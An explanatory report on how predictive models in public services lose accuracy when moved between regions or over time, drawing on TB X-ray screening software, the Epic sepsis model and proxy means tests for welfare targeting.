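# Testing AI models for distribution shift across regions and over time in public services

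## What is distribution shift, and why do public services meet it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. The two may differ in the people they cover, the season, the camera, how common a disease is, or what a recorded category means. Any of these differences can make a model less accurate, even if its code has not changed. Clinics, welfare offices, courts and farm advisory services all use such models. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish variation between places from variation over time. A model built in one hospital can fail in another because patients, devices or medical practices differ there. It can also fail in the original hospital as these things change, sometimes abruptly and sometimes too gradually for anyone to notice without regular checks.

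### A tuberculosis screening programme

Tuberculosis (TB) screening is a simple example. A health worker takes a digital chest X-ray, software scores the image, and the clinic refers everyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme of this kind around Kampala, Uganda, which used a product named qXR to screen 52,835 people aged 15 and over between June 2022 and March 2024.

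The X-ray is the model's *input*. The *label* is the true outcome of a case, which in Uganda meant the result of Xpert, a rapid molecular test on sputum. Developers fit the model to *training data*, which are past inputs with their labels. They usually hold back some labelled cases as a test set and report the model's accuracy on those. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out two weaknesses in that figure. It carries over to a new clinic only if the new patients and images resemble the old ones, and the clinic cannot easily check whether they do because images in live use arrive without labels.

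The software produces a *score*, which for qXR runs from 0 to 1, and the clinic acts on scores above a *threshold*. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Sung and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5. At 0.1, sensitivity rose to 89.9% and specificity fell to 83.6%. Moving the threshold always trades one against the other. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* treats the choice of threshold as a decision for the programme, based on local prevalence, the aims of screening and the capacity for laboratory tests.

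Two further measures describe the scores without fixing a threshold. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The Ugandan estimate was 0.92. The programme did not test people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of everyone screened, so Sung and colleagues assumed that one in a thousand of them would have tested positive. If the rate were three in a thousand, the AUC would drop to 0.83.

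*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to a group of patients, about 20% of them have the disease. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. The qXR score is not a probability. Among people who scored 0.9 or higher, 23.7% tested positive, compared with 0.8% of those who scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The risk at a given score also varied by age and sex. A 2% chance of a positive test corresponded to a score of 0.47 in men under 40 and 0.89 in women aged 40 and over. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses "calibration" in another sense. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a WHO toolkit for choosing a local threshold, which is a form of *recalibration*. Recalibration means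 adjusting a model's scores or threshold without retraining the model.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the input and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factorises in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the TB case, P(x) describes how common each sort of X-ray is, and P(y|x) is the probability of TB given a particular X-ray. P(y) is the prevalence of TB. P(x|y) describes what X-rays look like in people with TB and in people without it.

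Both forms are always true, but one is usually more natural. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) matches the first form to problems where the input causes the outcome, and the second to problems where the outcome causes the input. To tell which applies, Castro and colleagues suggest imagining an edit to the image and asking whether the label could have come out differently. Editing an X-ray would not change a sputum result, because the disease causes the shadow on the lung and the laboratory test does not use the image. If the label were a radiologist's opinion of the X-ray, editing the image could well change the label. The direction matters because it suggests which factor is likely to stay the same when the model is moved to a new setting.

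*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y|x), the risk for a given input, stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from general practice. Developers build a model to detect early Alzheimer's disease from speech, using recordings of native English speakers from one region. When the health service uses it nationally, patients speak with other accents and dialects, and the model flags healthy patients as impaired.

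Covariate shift does harm even though the true relation between input and outcome has not changed, because a fitted model only approximates that relation. The approximation is poor for kinds of cases that were scarce in training, and the shift makes those cases more common. The speech example also shows that the kinds of shift are hard to separate. If a phrase that signals confusion in one region is ordinary dialect in another, the same input implies a different risk in each, and P(y|x) has changed as well.

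*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less frequent, but cases with a given outcome look as they did before. It is also called target drift, prior probability shift or prevalence shift. Guan and colleagues give the example of a disease model that is used in ordinary times and then in an outbreak. At a fixed threshold, pure label shift does not change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only among true cases and specificity only among non-cases. The AUC also stays the same, but the probability that a positive result is correct changes, and calibration gets worse.

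*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), so that the same input now implies a different risk. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, calls it perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a predictive model estimates. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the arithmetic below shows, but by an amount that can be calculated from the old and new prevalence. Concept drift proper is a change in P(y|x) that the new prevalence cannot explain.

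Welfare targeting is one public service that meets distribution shift. A *proxy means test* is a model that predicts household consumption from assets and demographics to decide who receives benefits. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock rank it among the most common eligibility criteria in low- and middle-income countries. A household of five with a tin roof and a radio might live a little above the poverty line until a drought halves its income. It still has the roof and the radio, so the model's prediction doesn't change even though the household is now poor. Researchers writing for the World Bank found this pattern in models that estimate poverty from survey data. In a shock, welfare can fall sharply while housing, assets, education and household size barely change. More complex algorithms failed in a similar way because their inputs didn't reflect the shock.

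### The same model at two prevalences

Label shift is the easiest kind to work through with numbers. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the minimum target for a TB triage test, which sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults with a persistent cough. With sensitivity set at 90%, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%, and only three products reached 70%. Accuracy also differed between the study's seven countries.

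Now use the model on 10,000 people in a clinic where 12% have TB, and on another 10,000 in a community where 1% do.

| | 12% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 1,200 | 100 |
| People without TB | 8,800 | 9,900 |
| True referrals (90% of those with TB) | 1,080 | 90 |
| False referrals (30% of those without TB) | 2,640 | 2,970 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 29% | 3% |
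| Missed cases | 120 | 10 |
| Laboratory tests per case found | 3.4 | 34 |

The model has not changed. The share of correct referrals, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value, falls because there are fewer cases to find and slightly more people to flag by mistake. For a prevalence p it equals

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Using odds gives the same answer in fewer steps. A person with TB is three times as likely to exceed the threshold as a person without it (90% against 30%), so a referral triples the odds of TB in any population. The odds rise from 12:88 to 36:88 in the clinic, a probability of 29%, and from 1:99 to 3:99 in the community, a probability of 3%.

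A manager could easily miss the difference because the queue at the laboratory looks much the same. Total referrals fall only from 3,720 to 3,060, but it takes ten times as many referrals to find each case. Software that reports a risk instead of a raw score has the same problem. Suppose its risks are well calibrated in the clinic, and it gives a certain X-ray a 50% risk of disease. In the community, the odds of disease for that X-ray are 13.5 times lower, so the true risk is about 7%.

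Both prevalences are realistic. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* puts TB prevalence at 10–20% among people in triage and below 5% among people screened in the wider population. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) studied 1,890 people in Lusaka for *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*. Nine in ten had at least one symptom, and 15.3% had TB. The Union, an international lung health organisation, puts TB prevalence in Delhi at 747 per 100,000, or about 0.75%.

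In live programmes, as expected, a larger share of flagged people had TB where the disease was more common. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports that software flagged 10.9% of 168,568 residents of Delhi's slums, and that 5.2% of those who completed the laboratory test had TB. This is higher than the 3% in the table because the Delhi system flagged only about one in ten people without TB, while the model in the table flags three in ten. Min's *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026) describes a programme in Manila that at one point referred 32.6% of the people it screened and confirmed TB in 4.9% of those screened, or roughly one case for every seven referrals. The two cities used different products and thresholds, so prevalence explains only part of the difference.

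Moving a model to a new setting rarely produces pure label shift. WHO warns that people found through community screening tend to have earlier-stage disease than people who come to a clinic, so the same threshold may no longer give the same sensitivity. Here P(x|y) has changed along with P(y). *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader family of shifts, in which the new probability of each combination of x and y equals the old one multiplied by a function of x and a function of y. The result is covariate shift if the function of y is constant, and label shift if the function of x is constant. Any sequence of these two shifts also belongs to the family. A community with more young people and less TB could fit this description. Milder disease would not, because it changes the X-rays of people with TB but not those of other people.

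A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to identify its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues, writing for an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, stress that changes in the inputs or in prevalence can produce the same decline as concept drift.

### Why public services are exposed

Public services tend to apply one model to many places. The Delhi programme covered 349 slum clusters in six districts with one product, and a welfare ministry may score a whole country with one formula. WHO advises in its toolkit that one country may need separate threshold studies for a city hospital, for health centres that screen miners and for a rural community. A national accuracy figure can hide a district where the model does badly.

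True outcomes also become known late, or only for the people the model selected. Measuring household consumption takes a survey, which few offices can repeat every year, and the results soon go out of date. In *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, a study from Burkina Faso, Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020) observe that benefits typically arrive long after the targeting exercise and that households often move in and out of poverty. Benefits may therefore go to the wrong families even if the targeting was accurate when it was done.

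Health systems acquire X-ray machines over many years through uncoordinated budgets and donors, so the equipment varies and the images differ. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports that results in South Africa and Lesotho varied with the X-ray hardware. Castro and colleagues describe the same problem with brain scans, where a team may train a model on images from a high-resolution research scanner and then offer it to hospitals with weaker scanners.

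Distribution shift is a bigger problem when contracts run for years but testing ends once the system is accepted, because the population, clinical guidelines and machines keep changing. In its guidance for health and care services, the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, warns that the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies can decline over time, and lists monitoring as a legal requirement in Great Britain.

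The people affected can do little to correct any of this. A shop whose recommendations get worse loses customers and has a reason to find out why. But a family wrongly excluded by a proxy means test cannot apply to another welfare ministry, and someone with TB whose X-ray scores just below the threshold goes home believing the result was clear.

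## How much accuracy is lost when a model moves to a new region?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to enough to make a model useless. It depends on the model, the new region and how testers measure accuracy. Some of the clearest evidence comes from tuberculosis software, because researchers have run several products on the same patients in several countries.

### Seven tuberculosis products in seven countries

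Worodria and colleagues collected chest X-rays from adults who came to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam after coughing for at least two weeks. The patients also gave sputum for a rapid molecular test and for culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow TB bacteria. Patients counted as having TB if either test was positive, and as free of TB only if the molecular test and at least two cultures were negative.

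The team set each product's threshold so that it detected 90% of the TB cases in the whole sample of 3,901 people. At those thresholds, the least specific product (30.9%) would lead to laboratory tests for 691 of every 1,000 people without TB, compared with 265 for the most specific, CAD4TB (73.5%).

An earlier analysis of the same cohort covered 3,927 patients and five of the products. At a single threshold, CAD4TB's sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5% in the best country, and its specificity from 67% to 83.6%. It met both targets for a triage test, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, only in South Africa. The share of patients with TB ranged from 9% in India to 41% in Madagascar, but this alone cannot explain the differences, because pure label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. Chance may explain some of them. Tanzania, for example, had only 35 confirmed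 cases, of which the software detected 28.

The researchers then chose a separate threshold for each country, again aiming for 90% sensitivity. In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar they could raise the threshold, and specificity was between 77% and 81%. In Tanzania they had to lower it, and specificity fell to 48%. Three-quarters of the Tanzanian patients with a positive molecular test had low levels of bacteria in their sputum, so their disease may have been milder and harder to see on an X-ray.

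The 2026 comparison found that adjusting the thresholds for each population reduced the differences between countries and between groups of patients, except in people with HIV, people aged 50 or over and people who had previously had TB.

### What a new threshold can and cannot repair

An invented example shows why an adjustment can work for one population and fail for another. Suppose a product scores X-rays from 0 to 100, and the clinic that tested it refers everyone who scores 50 or more. Of every 100 people with TB, 90 reach that threshold, including 12 who score in the fifties. Of every 100 people without TB, 30 reach it, including 15 who score in the fifties, and another 19 score in the forties.

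In clinic B, an older X-ray machine lowers everybody's score by 10 points. In clinic C, the machine is the same as in the original clinic, but TB is milder, so scores are 10 points lower only for people with TB.

| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 50 | 90% | 70% |
| Clinic B, all scores lower | 50 | 78% | 85% |
| Clinic B, new threshold | 40 | 90% | 70% |
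| Clinic C, only TB scores lower | 50 | 78% | 70% |
| Clinic C, new threshold | 40 | 90% | 51% |

At the old threshold, both clinics miss 22% of their TB cases. Clinic B can recover all the lost accuracy by moving the threshold to 40, because the model still ranks its patients in the same order. Moving the threshold works for any change that keeps the order. If every score s becomes g(s), where g is an increasing function, the people above the threshold g(t) are exactly those who used to be above t, and the AUC stays the same.

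In clinic C, the model ranks people with TB lower relative to people without it than it did originally. The clinic can still reach 90% sensitivity, but it has to refer 49 of every 100 people without TB instead of 30. No threshold restores both original figures, so the clinic needs a model that ranks its patients better or a different test.

People with HIV and people with past TB resemble the patients at clinic C. TB patients who also have HIV often carry few bacteria and show fewer changes in the lungs, so their scores fall towards those of people without TB. Past TB can leave lasting marks on the lungs, which raise the scores of people who no longer have the disease. In the earlier analysis, CAD4TB's specificity at 90% sensitivity was 46% in people with HIV and 58% in people with past TB. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*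 (2021) reported that most of the products it covered performed significantly worse in people with past TB, and that the X-ray machine also affected the performance of some.

A national average can hide poor accuracy for some groups of patients. In South Africa, 38% of the patients had HIV and 32% had previously had TB, yet it was the only country where CAD4TB met both targets at the common threshold. A programme there could approve the product based on its overall results and still serve patients with HIV or previous TB badly.

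WHO asks each programme to calibrate the threshold for its own setting and population because the evaluations it reviewed showed substantial variation between settings, even for the same product at the same threshold. Calibration is meant to keep accuracy, the number of cases found and the demand for laboratory tests in line with plans. WHO's handbook links to a protocol for collecting the data and to an online tool that calculates sensitivity and specificity across a range of thresholds. Programmes could also use these data to detect a ranking problem, because they would see that no threshold in the range gives an acceptable combination of sensitivity and specificity.

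### The Epic sepsis model

It can be hard to tell how much of a model's loss in accuracy came from the move itself, as an example from hospitals shows. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

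*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would also have caused the model to miss more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC.

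The new hospital explains only part of the gap, because the researchers also changed the label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and did not credit the model for alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh objected that Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

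Later work shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version of the model that the Mass General Brigham hospitals had trained on their own records. For the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same model scores, the AUC was 0.94 with a definition based on US quality reporting, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.85 with the one for public health surveillance. A hospital that uses a different definition from the developer's could therefore see a gap of 0.09 even if the model lost no accuracy in the move.

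Differences in definition don't fully explain the variation in accuracy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models. For the original sepsis model, nine of the 11 results came from a single study of nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. One team produced all nine figures, so differences in definition are unlikely to have caused that spread.

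| Epic model | Developer's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests | Range across outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration model lost almost no accuracy on average, although individual results varied widely. Some of the lowest figures come from narrow groups of patients. The 0.51 for readmission, for example, comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital. A model may rank patients poorly within such a group because they are more alike than general admissions are.

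Epic released the revised sepsis model in 2022 and allowed hospitals to tune it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems that had tuned it this way. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The original model, running in the background, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. This is good evidence of an improvement, since the study tested both versions on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The absolute figures may be somewhat high because alerts can prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis label, although the overall rate of sepsis did not change after the launch.

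The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between sites. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even with local thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

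All four systems had tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version in three Boston-area hospitals without showing the scores to clinicians. When they used only each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, which suggests that the revised model performs better at new hospitals than the original did. When they instead tested at each hour whether the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six in the analysis by patient. A buyer comparing two validation studies needs to know which method each used and how each defined sepsis.

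### A harder place or a model that travelled badly?

Prediction is harder in some places than in others, even for a model built there. Wong and colleagues suspect that the sepsis model works better for infections that start outside the hospital than for those that start inside it. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, where the AUC was lowest. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar effect within one hospital group. With the research definition, their locally trained model had an AUC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Patients well enough to go home are probably easy to rule out, so a hospital with many of them will have a higher AUC.

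The overall fall in accuracy therefore has two parts. Write A(home, new) for the accuracy of a model trained at home and tested in the new place, and label the other combinations in the same way. Then

A(home, home) − A(home, new) = [A(home, home) − A(new, new)] + [A(new, new) − A(home, new)]

The difference between A(home, home) and A(new, new) is *local difficulty*, which measures how much less predictive these inputs are in the new region, even for a model trained there. The difference between A(new, new) and A(home, new) is *transfer loss*, the accuracy lost because the model was trained elsewhere. Retraining on local data can recover the transfer loss, but reducing local difficulty requires better inputs or a different method.

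Poverty can be much harder to predict in some countries than in others, even when each model is trained and tested in the same country. In *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, Yamin (2026) built proxy means tests for nine African countries. In each country, he fitted the model to 500 households, tested it on the remaining households from the same survey and repeated this 500 times. The models explained 48% of the variation in household consumption in Nigeria but only 12% in Ethiopia.

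Suppose a ministry used the Nigerian model in Ethiopia and it explained 10% of the variation there, down from 48% in Nigeria. A model trained in Ethiopia would have explained only 12%, so two of the 38 points would be lost by moving the model and 36 because prediction is harder in Ethiopia. The ministry would gain little by paying for an Ethiopian version of the same model.

It might also conclude that neither version is good enough. Yamin's Ethiopian model classed 18.6% of people as poor, when about 40% were. He simulated cash payments based directly on its predictions and scored them on a measure that penalises both remaining poverty and payments that lift a household above the poverty line. The payments scored worse than paying nobody. In Nigeria, the same method achieved half the improvement that perfect information would have allowed.

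*Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (2026) found a similar pattern, with large differences between countries and very little transfer loss. It trained models on all but one of five countries and tested them on the one left out. The AUC was 0.87 in Afghanistan and 0.84 in India, but 0.67 in Myanmar, 0.65 in Nepal and 0.62 in Pakistan. Models trained within each country differed from the transferred ones by only about 0.006 on average, so the low AUC in Pakistan isn't enough to show that the model failed to transfer there. A simpler baseline fitted in each country did slightly better than the transferred model, so a small transfer loss doesn't prove that a model is worth importing.

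In other cases, most of the loss comes from the move. *Machine Learning Across Cultures* (2016) studied who takes up mobile money in Ghana, Zambia and Pakistan. The same method worked in all three countries when the researchers trained it locally, but the model from Ghana did poorly in the other two. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its accuracy fell in countries missing from the training data, especially in rural areas. Adding training examples from those countries closed most of the gap. The extra examples would not have helped so much if the new countries had simply been harder to predict.

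The direction of the move also matters. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to predict childhood anaemia in each of 16 countries and tested them in the other 15. A model that worked well when moved from country A to country B did not necessarily work well from B to A. This could happen just because anaemia is harder to predict in one of the two countries, but that cannot explain why models trained in some countries, including Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia, transferred better to many destinations. A ministry choosing between two foreign models should therefore ask where each was trained, and shouldn't assume that a successful transfer between two countries also works in reverse.

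The fair comparison, then, is with a model trained in the new place, but this requires local labels, and a few hundred may not be enough. A local model trained on too few cases will be weak, which makes the imported model look better than it is. A clinic usually cannot train a local version of a commercial product such as the TB software, but it can compare the product with other products and human readers on the same patients. If they all struggle with people who have had TB before, the X-ray probably contains too little information to distinguish old disease from new.

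## How quickly does a model go out of date?

Some models keep their accuracy for years, while others lose it within weeks. The speed depends on how fast conditions change and on whether the model's inputs change with them. Researchers usually measure it by training a model on old data, scoring it against later outcomes and comparing it with a model trained on recent data. This is similar to comparing an imported model with a local one.

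### Proxy means tests

The best estimates of how slowly a model loses accuracy come from proxy means tests. A welfare office records the assets, housing and members of every household in a registry, uses these records to predict which households are poor, and typically waits five to eight years before updating them. Aiken and colleagues simulated the effect of this delay with 25 survey rounds from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. Each round between 2008 and 2019 measured the consumption of the same households, so the researchers could check old predictions against later poverty.

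In each country, the study trained a model on three-quarters of the households in one survey round, applied it to the remaining quarter using data from the same round, and compared the predictions with consumption in a later round. It did this for every available pair of rounds, with gaps of one to ten years, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the households.

Suppose a programme has money for 30% of households. Its *targeting error* is the share of the poorest 30% that the model leaves out. Because the number of places is fixed, a better-off household takes the place of each poor one left out, so the exclusion and inclusion error rates are equal.

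The targeting error averaged 37.1% with a current model and current data, and rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Out of 1,000 households, 300 would be poor by this definition. An up-to-date test would miss 111 of those 300, and a five-year-old test would miss about 137. A lottery would miss 210, so the old test is still far better than chance.

The six-country study is a working paper, which Aiken now lists under a new subtitle. In a 2023 conference abstract, Aiken and colleagues found the same annual rise in data from four African countries, but from a starting point of 42.4%. At that rate, a delay of five to eight years would increase the number of errors by roughly a fifth to a third.

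The average hides large differences between the six countries:

| Country | Survey years | Targeting error when up to date | Average increase per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 2011–2015 | 44% | 2.2 |
| Ghana | 2009–2017 | 31% | 2.2 |
| Nigeria | 2010–2018 | 35% | 1.9 |
| Peru | 2015–2019 | 23% | 1.3 |
| Tanzania | 2008–2019 | 45% | 0.8 |
| Uganda | 2009–2015 | 44% | 3.9 |

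Part of the contrast between Tanzania and Uganda may come from the method. The researchers fitted a straight line through zero, which assumes that a model loses the same amount of performance every year. If most of the loss comes early, models will seem to decay faster in a country with short gaps between surveys than in one with long gaps. Uganda's gaps ran from one to six years, while Tanzania's were all two years or longer. Tanzania also had only 424 households, so each test there used about 106 households. An office should therefore treat 1.7 points as a rough planning figure and expect its own rate to differ.

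Earlier studies disagreed more widely. Aiken and colleagues cite research on five African countries in which errors rose by seven to nine points within one or two years. That study probably overstated the loss because it tested the up-to-date model on the same households used to train it. Research in Bolivia found no effect from using a three-year-old model, and research in Sri Lanka found no loss over nine months. Both may have covered too short a period to detect a change of this size. Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere estimated a loss of about two points a year in Burkina Faso.

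### Old records and old models

An office can update its model, its household records or both. A new model requires a consumption survey of several thousand households, while new records require a visit to every household in the registry. To separate the two effects, Aiken and colleagues also tested combinations in which the model and the records had different ages. For a programme that covers 30% of households, they estimated the additional targeting error, in percentage points, as

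1.85u + 0.65v − 0.15uv

where u is the age of the household records in years and v is the age of the model. Each year of age in the records does nearly three times as much harm as a year of age in the model. The last term is negative, so the two kinds of harm partly overlap. For delays of five years, the formula gives:

| Household records | Model | Additional targeting error |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Five years old | 3.3 points |
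| Five years old | Current | 9.3 points |
| Five years old | Five years old | 8.8 points |

An office with five-year-old records would gain nothing by replacing only the model. The new model would learn what owning a mobile phone implies about wealth today, but the registry would still show who owned one five years ago. The half-point difference between the last two rows suggests that a model should come from about the same period as the records it uses, though it is too small to prove that the newer model does worse.

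A model becomes less accurate over time if the relation between a household's characteristics and its consumption changes, which is called concept drift. Even if that relation is stable, old records become inaccurate because households change. Aiken and colleagues cite a study of Rwanda in which 87% of households changed size within four years, and almost all changed in at least one characteristic that a registry would record.

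A more sophisticated model lost accuracy at much the same rate as the standard linear model. It used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and its targeting error started about two points lower.

Mobile phone records are another option, since an office can obtain them without visiting anyone. Aiken and colleagues estimate that targeting with phone data performs about ten points worse than a fresh proxy means test, so it might do better than a test that is six or more years old. But models based on phone data also go out of date. In Togo, using models or data about 18 months old reduced accuracy by 4–6%, according to slides by Sukhtankar (2025). The comparison therefore favours phone data only if the office keeps its model current.

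### When incomes fall suddenly

An average of 1.7 points a year is a poor guide to what happens in a recession. In *Shooting a Moving Target*, Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) studied 4,049 families in Colombia's social registry before, during and after the economic crisis of 2020. They built a proxy means test on 2019 data, left it unchanged and measured the share of households below the extreme poverty line that it excluded. That share rose from about 30% in 2019 to about 35% in 2020, then returned to about 30% in 2021.

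The test missed many newly poor families in 2020, when the share of households whose main earner lost a job rose from 31% to 55%. Exclusion error rose by about as much as in three years of average decay in the six-country study, though the two studies define error differently. An office that checked its test only in 2019 and 2021 would have concluded that it was stable. The researchers collected all three years of data in one round of phone interviews, so the figures depend partly on how well people remembered their earlier incomes.

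Beuermann and colleagues also simulated letting households report assets they had lost. This barely improved targeting, whereas adding information about job losses and other shocks reduced the exclusion error. The result is consistent with the finding that old household records cause most of the harm. New records capture how families grow and move house over five years, but a recession cuts incomes before it changes what families own.

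Statistical agencies have the same difficulty when estimating national poverty rates. Low-income countries measure household consumption only about once every seven years. Between these surveys, an agency can train a model on the last full survey and apply it to a shorter one that covers housing, education and work but not consumption.

The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, by Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, examines poverty models in three countries, including Uganda and Afghanistan. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the pandemic lockdowns, but models with only the usual inputs predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, it rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between 2011/12 and 2016/17, but these models predicted between 34% and 43%. When the researchers added indicators that change quickly, such as whether a household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, linear regression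 gave 21.2% for Uganda and 53.3% for Afghanistan.

The same models performed well in Rwanda between 2005/06 and 2010/11 without the extra indicators. The economy was growing, and housing and assets improved along with welfare. The models' performance declined less over those five years than it did over a much shorter interval in Uganda. These three cases are illustrative, though, and the team is still extending its evidence to more than 50 countries.

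*Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) explains when the extra, fast-changing indicators should help. A model trained only on slow-changing characteristics, such as housing and education, works only if the distribution of welfare among households with the same characteristics stays the same. A recession changes that distribution by making those households poorer. Adding the fast-changing indicators solves the problem if welfare is distributed the same way before and after the shock among households that match on both the characteristics and the indicators. This would hold, for example, if families who live in similar houses and eat meat equally often were about equally well off before and after the shock.

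Predicting a poverty rate requires more stability than predicting an average. If average welfare for a given x and z stays the same but some households gain while others lose, predictions of the average would still be right, but the number of households below the poverty line could change. The whole distribution of welfare for a given x and z has to remain stable, and an agency can't check this directly without current consumption data.

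Giving more weight to households in the old data that resemble the new population doesn't solve the problem either. These weights change the mix of x, so they can correct for covariate shift. If x has hardly changed, the weights have little to correct, and the model's relation between x and welfare is still wrong. *Stress Testing Survey to Survey Imputation* (Corral Rodas, Ham and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that reweighting could leave substantial errors when the economy had changed.

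### The World Bank's prediction challenge

A public competition tested whether outside experts could do better. According to the World Bank's *Poverty Prediction Challenge* (2026), 1,322 people registered between November 2025 and February 2026 and submitted more than 500 valid solutions. They trained models on three surveys that included consumption data, then predicted consumption and poverty rates for three newer surveys after the organisers had removed the consumption data.

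During the competition, entrants saw their models' accuracy only on validation data from 2015–2018. The final ranking used data from 2022, after the pandemic. Entrants could submit several models, but they had to choose one to be ranked without seeing its 2022 results. An agency is in a similar position when it chooses a model before anyone knows the true poverty rate.

The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports that nearly half of the entrants chose a model that was not their best. Only one of the entrants whose best model would have placed in the top ten finished there. Models that did well on the earlier data usually did well in 2022 too, but small leads often disappeared or reversed.

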